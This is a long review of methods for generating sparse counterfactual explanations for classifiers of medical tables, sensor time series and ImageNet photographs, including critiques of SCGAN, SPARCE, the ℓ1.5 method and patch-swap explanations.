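The drop from 426 to 133 overstates the effect of SCGAN's new parts, because CounteRGAN ran with a tenth of SCGAN's penalty. With equal penalties, SCGAN changed 306 features in the full table and slightly more features than CounteRGAN in the reduced one. Its clearer gain is in validity. On Ionosphere, a table of radar signals with 34 features, SCGAN changed 8.4 features and CounteRGAN changed 21.8 with equal penalties. But DiCE changed only 5.5, and its counterfactuals were valid in 95.6 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent for SCGAN. Even the best result on the full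 breast cancer table changes a quarter of the features, far too many for a doctor to use as an explanation.

DiCE found no counterfactuals for the breast cancer patients within an hour. It also found none with 41 features, although it had produced 250 counterfactuals in 83 seconds for the 34 features of Ionosphere, so the number of columns can't be the whole explanation. SCGAN took about two hours on the full table, if its times are also in seconds. Most of that time was probably training. On a diabetes table with eight features, SCGAN took 3,557 seconds for 250 counterfactuals and DiCE took 15. At DiCE's rate, a hospital would need about 59,000 counterfactuals before SCGAN saved any time, even if SCGAN produced them instantly after training. Zhou and colleagues list avoiding retraining as future work.

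The classifier's low accuracy is a more serious problem. It was 57.69 percent with all 536 features and 76.92 percent with 41. These figures correspond to 15 and 20 correct predictions out of 26, which would be the size of the test set if the researchers had also cut the larger group down to 64 patients. With all 536 features, the classifier did little better than chance, so its counterfactuals reveal little about the disease.

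In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with 41 features, every counterfactual involved the tumour's progesterone receptor status, its HER2 status (HER2 is a protein that helps cancer cells grow) and the variance of contrast uptake between scans. They call these features causal and suggest that a doctor might treat the receptor status to improve the response. But the experiment shows only which values change the classifier's output. It can't establish that the features are causal, because a classifier can rely on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause.

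### Zeros built into the output layer

An ordinary output unit can return any number, so it rarely returns exactly zero, even when an ℓ1 penalty pushes its output toward zero. *Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series* (Lang, Giese and colleagues, 2022) solves this by changing the generator's last layer. Its method, SPARCE, explains classifications of recordings of several simultaneous signals.

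Sensor recordings have many entries, but changing scattered entries is rarely useful. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an electrocardiogram in which an arrhythmia occupies one segment. A cardiologist can judge a change to that segment, but twenty altered points spread across the recording would look like noise. A change confined to a few sensors is also easier to trace to a physical event, such as the movement of one arm. The survey adds that a change at one moment may require matching changes at others to keep the pattern realistic.

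SPARCE has a generator, a discriminator and a fixed classifier, like SCGAN. Its generator and discriminator are LSTMs, networks that process a sequence step by step and carry information along. For each entry of the recording, the generator computes two numbers, a and b, and the change is

δ = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)

If a is 0.4 and b is −0.2, the entry rises by 0.4. If a is −0.3 and b is 0.5, it falls by 0.5. If both are negative, the change is zero. The generator can easily leave an entry unchanged because this layer gives zero over a range of values, rather than at only one value as a plain output unit does.

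The training objective is a weighted sum of five losses. Two of them reward realism and the target class. The similarity loss is the ℓ1 distance, and the sparsity loss is the ℓ0 count of changed entries. The smoothness loss adds up how much the change itself varies from one time step to the next:

Σₜ ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖₂

Suppose one signal rises by 0.2 at five time steps. If the steps are consecutive, the change varies only at the beginning and end of the stretch, so the smoothness loss is 0.4. If they are five isolated spikes, each one adds 0.4 and the loss is 2. The similarity and sparsity losses are the same in both cases, so only the smoothness loss favours the single stretch.

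Lang and colleagues used three datasets. Catching contains the arm positions of people catching a ball, some healthy and some with autism or spinocerebellar ataxia, a disease that impairs coordination. A counterfactual must leave the ball's two coordinates unchanged. MotionSense contains recordings from phones in the pockets of people who were walking, jogging or using stairs. Moving Box is synthetic, and only the entries inside a known box determine the class.

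| Data | Signals × time steps | Entries changed by SPARCE (%) | Average ℓ1 change per entry, SPARCE / CounteRGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching | 20 × 60 | 27 | 0.09 / 0.12 |
| MotionSense | 12 × 100 | 22 | 0.22 / 0.33 |
| Moving Box | 50 × 50 | 30 | 0.40 / 0.59 |

CounteRGAN, an ordinary adversarial network and a version of the 2017 method all changed 100 percent of the entries. SPARCE's changes were also smaller in total, and on Moving Box they overlapped with the box much better than the other methods' changes did. Nearly all of SPARCE's counterfactuals reached the target class.

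The last layer is mainly responsible for the sparsity of SPARCE's counterfactuals. Without the sparsity and smoothness losses, SPARCE differs from CounteRGAN mainly in that layer, and on Catching it still changed only 32 percent of the entries. Adding the sparsity loss gave 33 percent, which is unsurprising because that loss is a count and provides no gradient for training. On Moving Box, the counterfactuals were sparser without either loss, at 26 percent. The smoothness loss can work against sparsity because it doesn't penalize a constant shift of the entire recording. On MotionSense, adding it alone raised the share of changed entries from 22 to 32 percent.

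The main results also use the most favourable target class in each dataset. For MotionSense, that was walking upstairs; with jogging as the target, SPARCE changed 45 percent of the entries. On Catching, it changed 27 percent to make a trial look healthy, but 47 percent to make it look like a trial by a patient with ataxia. Even the best results change more than 250 entries, so a person would have to look at them as a picture or a curve.

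The arm positions allow a plausibility check that most tables don't. If a counterfactual moves the wrist but not the elbow, the forearm may change length. Lang and colleagues measured the distances from shoulder to elbow and from elbow to wrist, and SPARCE kept these distances closest to those in the real recordings. They note that a full check would also need the joint angles.

### Stretches of time or single sensors

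Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested *TriShGAN*, SPARCE's direct successor, on four datasets. It keeps the two-ReLU layer and adds a step before the generator. This step uses the training data to find shapelets, short stretches of signal whose presence best separates the classes. In a new recording, it keeps the stretches that most resemble the shapelets of the recording's class and sets everything else to zero. The generator therefore works only from the informative parts, and Ma and colleagues report that this makes the counterfactuals sparser.

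TriShGAN also has an extra loss intended to move counterfactuals further from the decision boundary, so that they remain valid if the model changes slightly. It is

max(0, distance to the original class − distance to the target class + margin)

where the distances are averages over a few recordings from each class. As printed, this loss is lowest when the counterfactual is near its original class and far from the target class, which seems to be the opposite of what Ma and colleagues intend. Either the labels are the wrong way round in the paper or the other losses do the work of moving the counterfactual.

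*Multi-SpaCE* (2025) lets the user choose the balance between sparsity and plausibility. It returns a Pareto front, a set of counterfactuals in which none can be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. In an example from a dataset of spoken words, the most plausible counterfactuals changed all the channels at the same time steps. Sparser ones changed different channels at different times and looked less like real recordings. Signals from one body usually change together, so a brief change to all the sensors may be more believable than a change to only one or a few.

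The comparison in *Multi-SpaCE* includes CoMTE and DiscoX, which are at opposite extremes in how much of the input they change. CoMTE replaces entire channels, so it is sparse in sensors but not in time. DiscoX makes very sparse changes but often fails to change the prediction to the target class.

### Ordinary tables from 2021 to 2026

SCGAN and SPARCE train their generators with the classifier's gradients, which decision trees don't have. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) uses only the classifier's predictions. An encoder compresses the factual input, a network called the actor outputs a new position in this latent space, and a decoder turns that position back into a row of the table. The reward is 1 if the classifier assigns the target class and 0 otherwise. A second network, the critic, learns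 to predict the reward. The critic is differentiable, so its gradient can guide the actor in place of the classifier's.

The actor also minimises a sparsity loss, the ℓ1 distance for numerical features and the ℓ0 count for categorical ones. Users can set limits for each feature, such as letting age rise by at most five years. Spambase, the widest table in the study, has 57 numerical features. On it, 99.2 percent of the counterfactuals were valid, and their ℓ1 distance was 0.17, compared with 0.28 for a version of DiCE that searches at random. Samoilescu and colleagues don't report how many of the 57 features changed. They used linear models and trees as the classifiers for tables, and neural networks only for images.

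DiCoFlex lets the user choose the degree of sparsity after training. It is a normalising flow, a network that turns random noise into samples and can also compute how probable each sample is. Its training examples pair each person with nearby people from the target class, where nearness depends on an exponent p:

d(x, x′) = (Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Suppose one neighbour differs in a single feature by 0.9, and another differs in three features by 0.1 each. With p = 2, the sums are 0.81 and 0.03, so the second neighbour is much closer. With p = 0.01, every difference contributes almost 1 whatever its size, so the sums are 1.00 and 2.93 and the first neighbour is closer. The network receives p as an input during training, so a user can later ask for sparse changes by setting p to 0.01.

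The lower exponent mostly shifted changes between numerical and categorical features. On Lending Club, a table of loans with eight numerical and four categorical features, it reduced the share of changed numerical features from 84 to 74 percent but raised the share of changed categorical ones from 41 to 64 percent, so about 8.4 of the 12 features changed with either setting. On four of the five tables, the total moved by less than a quarter of a feature, and on the fifth it fell by one feature. The exponent influences which neighbours the network learns from, but it doesn't hold any feature at its original value. The gates of Panagiotou and Ntoutsi do hold features at their original values, and their networks take less than 35 seconds to train and run on each dataset.

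*CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) also gets exact zeros, but does so by changing one feature at a time. Features it never selects keep their original values. It samples counterfactuals with probability proportional to a reward that can include sparsity, and users can block changes to chosen features without retraining the generator.

*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, September 2026) puts more weight on whether advice is feasible. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs into a smooth latent space and generates new ones. Its loss has seven parts. One penalises the number of changes, and others enforce rules such as that a higher degree requires a higher age. On Adult, 83 percent of FCx's counterfactuals satisfied this rule, compared with 12 percent of DiCE's, but FCx changed about 4.6 of the nine features and DiCE 3.5. On a larger census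 table with 41 attributes, which become 164 inputs after encoding, FCx changed 9.2 features and DiCE 9.4. Markou and colleagues tested how the sparsity penalty affects feasibility but not whether it reduces the number of changes.

*PAR* (2026), another generator for tables, also gives up some sparsity for plausibility. In Furman and colleagues' CEL benchmark of July 2026, DiCE, which searches separately for each person, still produced the sparsest counterfactuals. Generators are clearly faster, but they haven't consistently produced sparser counterfactuals than a search followed by pruning.

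### Failed cases and ignored changes

Comparisons of sparsity usually average over valid counterfactuals only. Samoilescu and colleagues point out that this favours methods that fail on difficult cases. Suppose five applicants could each get a loan with one change, and five others need four changes. A method that finds the fewest changes for everyone averages 2.5. Another method makes two changes for each of the first five and fails on the others. Its average of 2 looks better, although it does worse for all ten people.

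Real results show the same pattern. In Samoilescu and colleagues' tests on Spambase, a method called LORE had the smallest ℓ1 distance, 0.09, but only 9.5 percent of its counterfactuals were valid. In the DiCoFlex experiments on a table of credit card defaults, the method ReViSE changed 61 percent of the numerical features and succeeded for 17 percent of the people, while DiCoFlex with the low exponent changed 79 percent and succeeded for all of them.

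The problem remains when methods are compared only on cases that both can solve. As Samoilescu and colleagues note, a method that always tries to change a single feature will often fail, but the shared cases will all be ones where a single change is enough. A fairer figure would be the share of all people for whom a method finds a valid counterfactual with at most one change, at most two, and so on. In the loan example, the better method reaches 50 percent with one change and 100 percent with four, while the other reaches 50 percent with two changes and stays there.

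Counting failures as zero changes is no better. In Markou and colleagues' results on Folktables, another census dataset, the 2018 method of Dhurandhar and colleagues changed 0.55 features on average, although a valid counterfactual must change at least one. The method was valid in 54.6 percent of cases, so the average fits one change per success and none per failure. On the larger census table, it averaged 0.51 changes with a validity of more than 85 percent, which is impossible if both figures cover the same cases and the average counts whole features. Markou and colleagues give these low counts little weight because so many of the counterfactuals were invalid.

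The number of changed features also depends on the threshold below which a change is ignored. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi counted every difference in a numerical feature, and all six methods they compared with FlowCF changed at least 89 percent of those features. In the DiCoFlex experiments, which counted only changes of at least 5 percent of a feature's range, one of those six methods, DiCE, changed 72 percent on average. The two studies share four datasets but differ in other ways, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. It probably also matters for the methods compared with SPARCE, whose 100 percent figure includes changes too small to see on a plot.

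A threshold of 5 percent can hide changes that matter. If incomes range from 0 to £200,000, a raise of £9,000 counts as no change. In the earlier example, where 10,000 pixels each shift by 0.01, no pixel would count as changed, even though the class changed. Some threshold is reasonable, since a difference of one penny in income is negligible, but pruning is a better test because it discards a small change only if the model still predicts the new class without it.

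### How wide the tables are

| Method or benchmark | How it controls sparsity | What it counts | Widest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCGAN | ℓ1 penalty and dropout | every difference | 536 features |
| Reinforcement learning | ℓ1 for numbers, ℓ0 for categories | the same distances | 57 features |
| DiCoFlex | exponent p | numerical changes above 5% of the range, all categorical changes | 23 features |
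| FlowCF | gates | every difference | 23 features |
| FCx | penalty on the number of changes | changed features | 41 attributes, 164 inputs |
| CEL | depends on the method | fraction of features changed | 64 pixels |

Only one of these datasets is a table with hundreds of separate columns, and none has thousands. CEL's widest dataset contains 8-by-8-pixel images of digits, and its widest classification table has 23 features. The sensor recordings have 1,200 to 2,500 entries each, but these are repeated measurements of 12 to 50 signals. Ramon and colleagues and Vo and colleagues use tables with thousands of columns, but these contain words or records of behaviour and are mostly empty. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes counterfactuals as a method mainly for tables, with few extensions to high-dimensional data.

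For tables that are both wide and full, the evidence is therefore SCGAN's 250 counterfactuals for five patients. Medical tables of this kind also tend to have few rows. The Adult dataset has more than 32,000 people and about a dozen features, while SCGAN's discriminator probably had about 100 patients from which to learn which combinations of 536 values are realistic.

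## ImageNet photographs: sparse changes to pixels

ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to volcanoes. Classifiers usually read each photograph at 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, about 280 times as many as in SCGAN's breast cancer table. In 2022, Boreiko and colleagues looked for sparse counterfactuals for these photographs. They changed the pixel values directly, without a trained generator, so that the result would depend only on the classifier.

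Their method takes a target class t and a budget ε and looks for the altered photograph x′ that maximises

log p(t | x′), with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and every value of x′ between 0 and 1

where p(t | x′) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. The 2017 formula looks for a small change that reaches the new class. This one spends the whole budget on making the classifier as confident as possible, so the budget decides how far the picture moves. Some photographs needed only a small budget, while others needed a larger one because a colour or shape had to change a lot. Boreiko and colleagues therefore recommend letting users vary the budget and watch the changes develop.

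### Ordinary and robust classifiers

With an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the search produced adversarial examples. The network became highly confident in the target class, but the photographs showed no features of that class. The budget is easily large enough to allow this. Under the distance measure that Boreiko and colleagues chose, a budget of 50 is enough to shift all 150,528 values by about 0.018, or 4.5 of the 255 brightness steps. When an attacker could alter the test photographs by a quarter of that budget, about one step per value, the network's accuracy fell from 76 percent to zero.

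Adversarial training makes a classifier robust by training it on altered images. At each step, a search finds the small alteration that most increases the classifier's error on a training image, and the training then adjusts the weights so that the classifier labels the altered image correctly. Faint patterns become useless as evidence because small alterations can erase or reverse them. Spots, stripes and outlines are too large to remove this way, so the classifier comes to depend on them, and changing its decision requires changing them.

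Boreiko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that others had trained to resist small ℓ2 changes and trained it further to resist ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes. The resulting network's accuracy was 57.5 percent on unaltered photographs and 40.1 percent under the attack that had reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. The counterfactual search on this network added a cheetah's markings to a photograph of a cougar.

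*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) gives a related reason for preferring robust classifiers. Earlier research showed that one can change an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy, so they need not point towards anything a person would recognise. Adversarial training ties the gradients to the classifier's performance by using them to construct its altered images.

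A network that resists attacks can still produce poor counterfactuals. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, Boreiko and colleagues tested a network trained with random noise. It classified 71 percent of images correctly under an ℓ2 attack, but its counterfactuals showed few features of the target class. Another network, trained against changes in a measure of perceived similarity, produced strong artefacts. The ℓ2 radius used in adversarial training also mattered. A radius of 0.1 was too small, radii from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar pictures, and a radius of 1 produced more artefacts.

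### Twenty pixels that explain nothing

Limiting the number of changed pixels does not prevent adversarial examples. Tiny changes across the whole picture altered the decision of the ordinary ResNet-50, but the sparse attacks of Croce and Hein show that changing a few pixels can also be enough. In one photograph, they changed a network's decision by altering 20 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or 0.04 percent. The altered pixels are plainly visible as oddly coloured dots, but they have nothing to do with the new class.

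In a second kind of attack, Croce and Hein also kept each change hardly noticeable. They altered 2.7 percent of the pixels in the same photograph, and the result looked like the original. These attacks succeeded on 50 to 70 percent of images for standard networks. Unlike an applicant's income, a pixel has no meaning on its own, whether an attack changes 20 pixels or all 50,176. S-CFE had the same problem on digits when it applied only its 25-pixel limit.

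### Why the ℓ1.5 distance

Even with a robust classifier, the pictures depended heavily on the distance. Earlier researchers had used ℓ2, which Boreiko and colleagues found changed the whole photograph, including background unrelated to the object. With ℓ1 they had the opposite problem, and in a photograph of a dung beetle the search gave single pixels extreme, unnatural colours. They settled on ℓ1.5, which lies between the two. It is DiCoFlex's distance with exponent p = 1.5, where p = 1 gives ℓ1 and p = 2 gives ℓ2.

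The reason for these differences becomes clear if we treat the classifier as linear for a single step. Let wᵢ be the gradient for value i, that is, how quickly the log probability rises as that value increases. If we ignore the limits at black and white, the best way to spend the budget is to change each value in proportion to

|wᵢ|^(1/(p − 1))

For ℓ2 the exponent is 1, so a value with a tenth of the influence changes a tenth as much. For ℓ1.5 the exponent is 2, so the same value changes a hundredth as much. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the whole budget goes to the most influential value until it reaches the end of its range, then to the next most influential. ℓ1 therefore produces isolated pixels in garish colours.

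Suppose an object covers 10,000 of a photograph's values and the background covers 140,000, and each background value has a tenth of the influence of an object value. With ℓ2, 58 percent of the total change goes to the background because it covers so many more values. With ℓ1.5, only 12 percent goes to the background.

In one example, Boreiko and colleagues turned a photograph of a Samoyed into one of a Pomeranian and measured how far the changes lay from the dog, counting changes on the dog itself as zero. The average distance was 78 pixels for the ℓ2 version, 2.9 for ℓ1.5 and 0.04 for ℓ1. But the ℓ1 version reached a confidence of only 0.33, while ℓ1.5 reached 0.94 and ℓ2 reached 0.99.

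The ℓ1.5 counterfactuals are sparse only in that most of the change falls in a small part of the picture. The exponent of 2 makes weak changes much weaker but never zero, so nearly every value may differ from the original and count towards ℓ0. Rounding to whole brightness steps would remove many of these differences. Boreiko and colleagues don't count the changed pixels or prune the changes.

### Auto-Frank-Wolfe

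The usual attack algorithms take a step along the gradient and then project the result, which means moving it to the nearest point within the budget. There are fast projections for ℓ1 and ℓ2 but none for ℓ1.5. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which needs no projection. Their version, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient w of the log probability at the current image xᵏ.
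2. Solve a linear subproblem: among all images within the budget and the allowed range, find the image sᵏ that maximises Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ. This would be the best image if the classifier were linear.
3. Move part of the way there, to xᵏ⁺¹ = (1 − γ) · xᵏ + γ · sᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

The third operation is a convex combination, a weighted average of two images. Both images satisfy the budget and the range limits, and so does any weighted average of them. The algorithm therefore never has to bring an image back within these constraints after a step.

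The linear subproblem has an exact solution, even when pixel values must stay between black and white. For example, with two values whose gradients are 2 and 1 and an ℓ1.5 budget of 1, the best changes without range limits are 0.92 and 0.23, a ratio of 4 to 1. If the first value can rise by only 0.5, earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks would have solved the problem without this limit and then cut the first change to 0.5, leaving much of the budget unused. The exact solution gives the remainder to the second value, which then changes by 0.75. For a whole photograph, sorting the values by the point at which each reaches its limit gives the exact solution, so computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of values.

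The step size is

γ = M / (2 + √k)

where k is the number of the step, starting from 0, and M starts at 2. The first step therefore goes all the way to the solution of the linear subproblem, and later steps get shorter. Whenever progress stalls, the algorithm multiplies M by 0.75. With a fixed step size or a fixed schedule, someone has to find good settings for each classifier and number of steps. In a comparison with many such settings, the adaptive version reached the highest average log probability in runs of 75 steps and the second highest in runs of 25 and 125. Boreiko and colleagues used 75 steps for their counterfactuals, restarted the search five times from random points and kept the best result.

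### Image quality and the user study

Boreiko and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features in a separate network. A lower score means the sets are more alike. A method that hardly changes its photographs gets a good score because they were already real. With ℓ1.5, even the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 9.4 on normal test photographs, not far from the robust network's 6.9. Boreiko and colleagues therefore added a second set, made up of unusual photographs that need visible changes before they resemble ImageNet. On these, the ordinary network scored 50.3 and the robust one 22.6.

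They also asked 18 people to compare the three distances on 94 images, all made with the robust network. For each image, participants marked which versions looked realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the target class, and which made subtle but understandable changes. They could mark several versions or none. The table's score is the average over the two sets of photographs, and its last three columns give the percentage of judgements.

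| Distance | Budget | Fréchet score | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 400 | 22.6 | 23.5 | 37.5 | 34.7 |
| ℓ1.5 | 50 | 14.8 | 38.2 | 63.1 | 49.1 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 15.5 | 33.8 | 64.0 | 41.5 |

ℓ1 did worst on every measure. The choice between the other two is much closer. Participants found their changes about equally meaningful, and ℓ1.5 was ahead by 4.4 points on realism and 7.6 on subtlety. The reported p-values for these two gaps are 0.02 and 0.00005. A value as low as the second requires more than a thousand separate answers, so the test must have treated every answer as independent. But the answers came from 18 people looking at the same 94 images, and answers from one person or about one image tend to agree. The real uncertainty is larger than the p-values suggest.

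ℓ1.5 also has only slightly better Fréchet scores, and not with every classifier. For the robust network before its additional training, ℓ2 scored better, at 15.6 against 16.4 for ℓ1.5.

Even with ℓ1.5, participants judged the pictures realistic less than 40% of the time. Some requested changes were hopeless within the budget, such as turning a paddle into a bearskin hat. All the participants were machine learning researchers, though none worked on visual counterfactuals. They judged how the pictures looked, but nobody tested whether the pictures helped them predict the classifier's decisions.

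*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022), by largely the same group, edits photographs with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. In a second study, with 20 people, the diffusion edits scored 34.7 percent for realism and 62.0 percent for meaningful features, compared with 24.6 and 48.4 percent for the ℓ1.5 method. The ℓ1.5 method did worse than in the first study, perhaps because difficult images had budgets of up to 150. Its changes still scored higher for subtlety, at 50.6 percent against 45.0, and in a separate measurement their total size was less than half that of the diffusion edits.

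### Watermarks and green apples

The most useful result came from images that failed to show the target class. When Boreiko and colleagues altered images toward the class "granny smith", a green apple, marks resembling text kept appearing. In one case, the classifier labelled a bell pepper covered with such marks as a Granny Smith with a confidence of 0.94.

Almost none of the training photographs of Granny Smiths contained ordinary text, so the researchers suspected watermarks, the faint lettering that picture agencies print across their images. They checked the class's 1,300 training photographs and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from the agency iStockphoto. No other class seemed to have as many watermarks from a single agency.

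They then tested the idea by adding the iStockphoto watermark to the test photographs. Precision is the share of photographs classified as Granny Smiths that show Granny Smiths.

| Classifier | Precision before (%) | Precision after (%) | Overall accuracy before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1 | 43.8 | 57.5 / 50.4 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 90.3 | 53.2 | 76.0 / 62.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 90.3 | 68.3 | 86.6 / 84.1 |

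The percentages are consistent with a test set containing 30 photographs of Granny Smiths. If so, adding the watermark increased the number of other photographs that the ordinary ResNet-50 classified as Granny Smiths from 3 to 22. The number rose from 14 to 27 for the robust network and from 3 to 13 for EfficientNet-B7, a much more accurate network. If the other classes also had 30 photographs each, these errors were among almost 30,000 photographs. The watermark is therefore a real cue for the class, but it is rarely enough on its own to change the classification.

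In two further cases, the counterfactuals contained things that appear alongside the target animal in photographs. When the search changed an image of a coral reef so that the network would classify it as a tiger shark, the changed pixels formed a shark. When the target was a white shark, they formed a grid instead, and many training photographs of white sharks turned out to show the cages that protect divers. Counterfactuals for the tench sometimes contained fingers or faces, since anglers like to be photographed holding this fish.

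The counterfactuals revealed the cages without requiring a photograph of a white shark. A heatmap of important pixels could have revealed them only in a photograph that already contained a cage. The ℓ1.5 distance wasn't essential, though, because the ℓ2 counterfactuals also showed all three cues. The ℓ1 counterfactuals had too many artefacts to be useful.

### A difference in kind or in purpose

The marked bell pepper is still a bell pepper, so the classifier misclassifies it. An attacker could use the picture to fool the classifier, and Boreiko and colleagues used it to find a fault in the training data. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing with two uses.

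Browne and Swift make the best case that the difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples lies in whether people can understand the features that changed. Finding either one is the same mathematical problem, and no distance belongs to only one of them, since an attacker can also use ℓ1. The calculation also contains no information about what its numbers represent.

*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, argues that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are different because the altered inputs serve different purposes. Attackers often want an input far past the decision boundary, so that the classifier is confidently wrong. By that description, the objective of Boreiko and colleagues resembles an attacker's, because it maximises confidence.

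Freiesleben makes the best argument for a difference in kind between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. He objects to distinguishing them by purpose, because an engineer and an attacker can want the same altered input, and a definition should classify it the same way for both. His main criterion is that an adversarial example must be misclassified. A second, less important criterion is that an adversarial example only has to be close to the original, while a counterfactual has to be as close as possible, since otherwise it may include unnecessary changes. For example, taking the closest altered loan application that succeeds and also changing the applicant's gender would wrongly suggest that gender had mattered.

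The marked bell pepper is misclassified, which is Freiesleben's main criterion for an adversarial example, but it is still informative, so a misclassified image can explain something. Under his second criterion, most of Boreiko and colleagues' images would not count as counterfactuals, because their search uses its whole budget instead of stopping at the decision boundary. Browne and Swift's account clearly counts the bell pepper as an explanation, because people can recognise the lettering.

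Freiesleben also suggests why the same formula produces mostly errors on photographs. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and different classes lie far apart in that space. The nearest input classified differently is therefore likely to be one that training has not prepared the classifier for. He leaves open whether a better distance would lead to fewer adversarial examples.

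Boreiko and colleagues later kept the formula, distance and budget the same and changed only the classifier. This turned invisible changes into visible features. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) kept an ordinary classifier and changed the distance, measuring how much an edit changes the internal activations of a robust network. They reported meaningful counterfactuals on three image datasets and concluded, against Browne and Swift, that a suitable distance can separate explanations from attacks.

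The distance is probably only part of the explanation. An alteration that barely affects the robust network adds almost nothing to the distance, so an attack of that kind would count as very close. But Zaher and colleagues also build every image with a generator, and they start the search from a real example of the target class and move it towards the factual input. They call this starting point critical. In both experiments, the difference came from something outside the formula that already reflected what people can see.

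### Explaining a classifier that few people use

The robust ResNet-50 classifies 57.5 percent of photographs correctly and the ordinary one 76 percent, so anyone who needs accuracy will use the ordinary one. Augustin and colleagues themselves call the need for a robust classifier "a significant restriction". Explanations of the robust network also leave out faint patterns that the ordinary network relies on, because adversarial training discourages a network from using them. An adversarial example may even show more accurately what would have changed the ordinary network's decision, although a person can do nothing with it.

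The watermark is the best evidence that explanations of a robust network can be useful for ordinary ones. Boreiko and colleagues found it using the robust network, and it also misled both ordinary networks. This makes sense because the bias is in the training photographs, so any network trained on them can learn it. But the researchers had to test the ordinary networks separately to confirm this, and they report no such test for the cages or the fingers.

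Augustin and colleagues tried to explain ordinary classifiers directly, using a robust classifier to guide the edits. When the gradients of the two networks differ by more than 30 degrees, their method takes the direction closest to the robust gradient that is still within 30 degrees of the ordinary one. A small step in this direction always raises the ordinary network's confidence. Without the robust classifier, the edits were again close to adversarial examples, and *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a separate evaluation, confirmed that choosing the direction this way prevents them.

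Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object that viewers may credit the ordinary network with features that the robust network supplied. The geometry supports their objection. At 30 degrees, the direction has a component of 0.87 along the ordinary gradient and one of 0.5 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component comes from the robust network and, for a small step, has no effect on the ordinary network's confidence. Since the ordinary gradient alone produced hardly any visible change, most of what a viewer sees probably comes from the perpendicular component.

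Luu and colleagues avoid using a robust helper by editing only an important region, which they fill in with an image generator. On three pairs of similar ImageNet classes, they changed at least 98 percent of the decisions of two ordinary networks. In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) name the ℓ1.5 method as a forerunner and also combine a generator with a restricted region, but they tested on faces and chest X-rays instead of ImageNet.

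A generator can also mislead viewers. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, argue that methods with added encoders and generators neglect the classifier's own features and decision boundaries. A generator does not always prevent adversarial examples either. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compared several such methods on faces in October 2026. Two of the diffusion-based methods, DiME and ACE, changed most decisions through faint, low-contrast changes to the images.

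## Photographs edited by region: patch swaps and masked diffusion

The ℓ1.5 distance concentrates the change on the object but leaves few pixels unchanged. A stricter approach allows changes only in a small part of the photograph. The changes may still cover thousands of pixels, but a viewer has only one or two places to look. The earliest such method took the new content from a second photograph, while most newer methods generate it with a diffusion model.

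### Swapping cells between two photographs

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) compare a bird's photograph with one of another species to explain why a network classified the bird as it did. In their first example, the network recognises a crested auklet, and the explanation marks its beak and the beak of a red-faced cormorant. If the auklet had a beak like the cormorant's, the network would be more likely to classify it as a cormorant.

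The swap happens inside the network. The later layers of a convolutional network describe a photograph as a grid of cells, each with a list of numbers that summarises one area. For the bird photographs, the grid had 7 by 7 cells with 512 numbers each. The remaining layers compute the class from this grid, so one can edit the grid and see what class results:

new grid = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

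Here f(I) is the grid of the factual photograph and f(I′) is the grid of the other photograph. The vector a has a 1 for each replaced cell and a 0 for each cell that stays, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. P rearranges the cells of f(I′) so that any of them can go anywhere in f(I). The number of ones in a is the ℓ0 distance, counted in cells.

Each of the 49 cells can receive any of 49 replacements, so there are 2,401 possible swaps. The method tries them all, keeps the one that most raises the probability of the target class, and repeats with the remaining cells until the class changes. Like the greedy removal of words from a document, this search isn't guaranteed to find the fewest swaps.

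The search needed an average of 7.4 swaps (15 percent of the cells) when the second bird belonged to a random species and 5.3 (11 percent) when the two species looked alike. On handwritten digits, it needed 2.67 swaps in a grid of 16 cells. When Goyal and colleagues replaced the second photograph with another of the same species, the first swap changed the same cell of the factual photograph in 78 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent when they used a different second species. The marked area therefore depends on the second species, as it should in a counterfactual.

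Some swaps made no sense, such as one that replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Only 20 percent of the swaps exchanged the same body part. The network never classified a composite photograph; the published ones only illustrate the swaps. There may be no photograph that would produce the edited grid.

Goyal and colleagues also used the explanations to teach 26 graduate students to tell pairs of species apart. Students who saw the marked regions after each mistake later classified 78.8 percent of test photographs correctly. Students who saw a heatmap scored 74.3 percent, and those who were told only that they were wrong scored 71.1 percent. The differences were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

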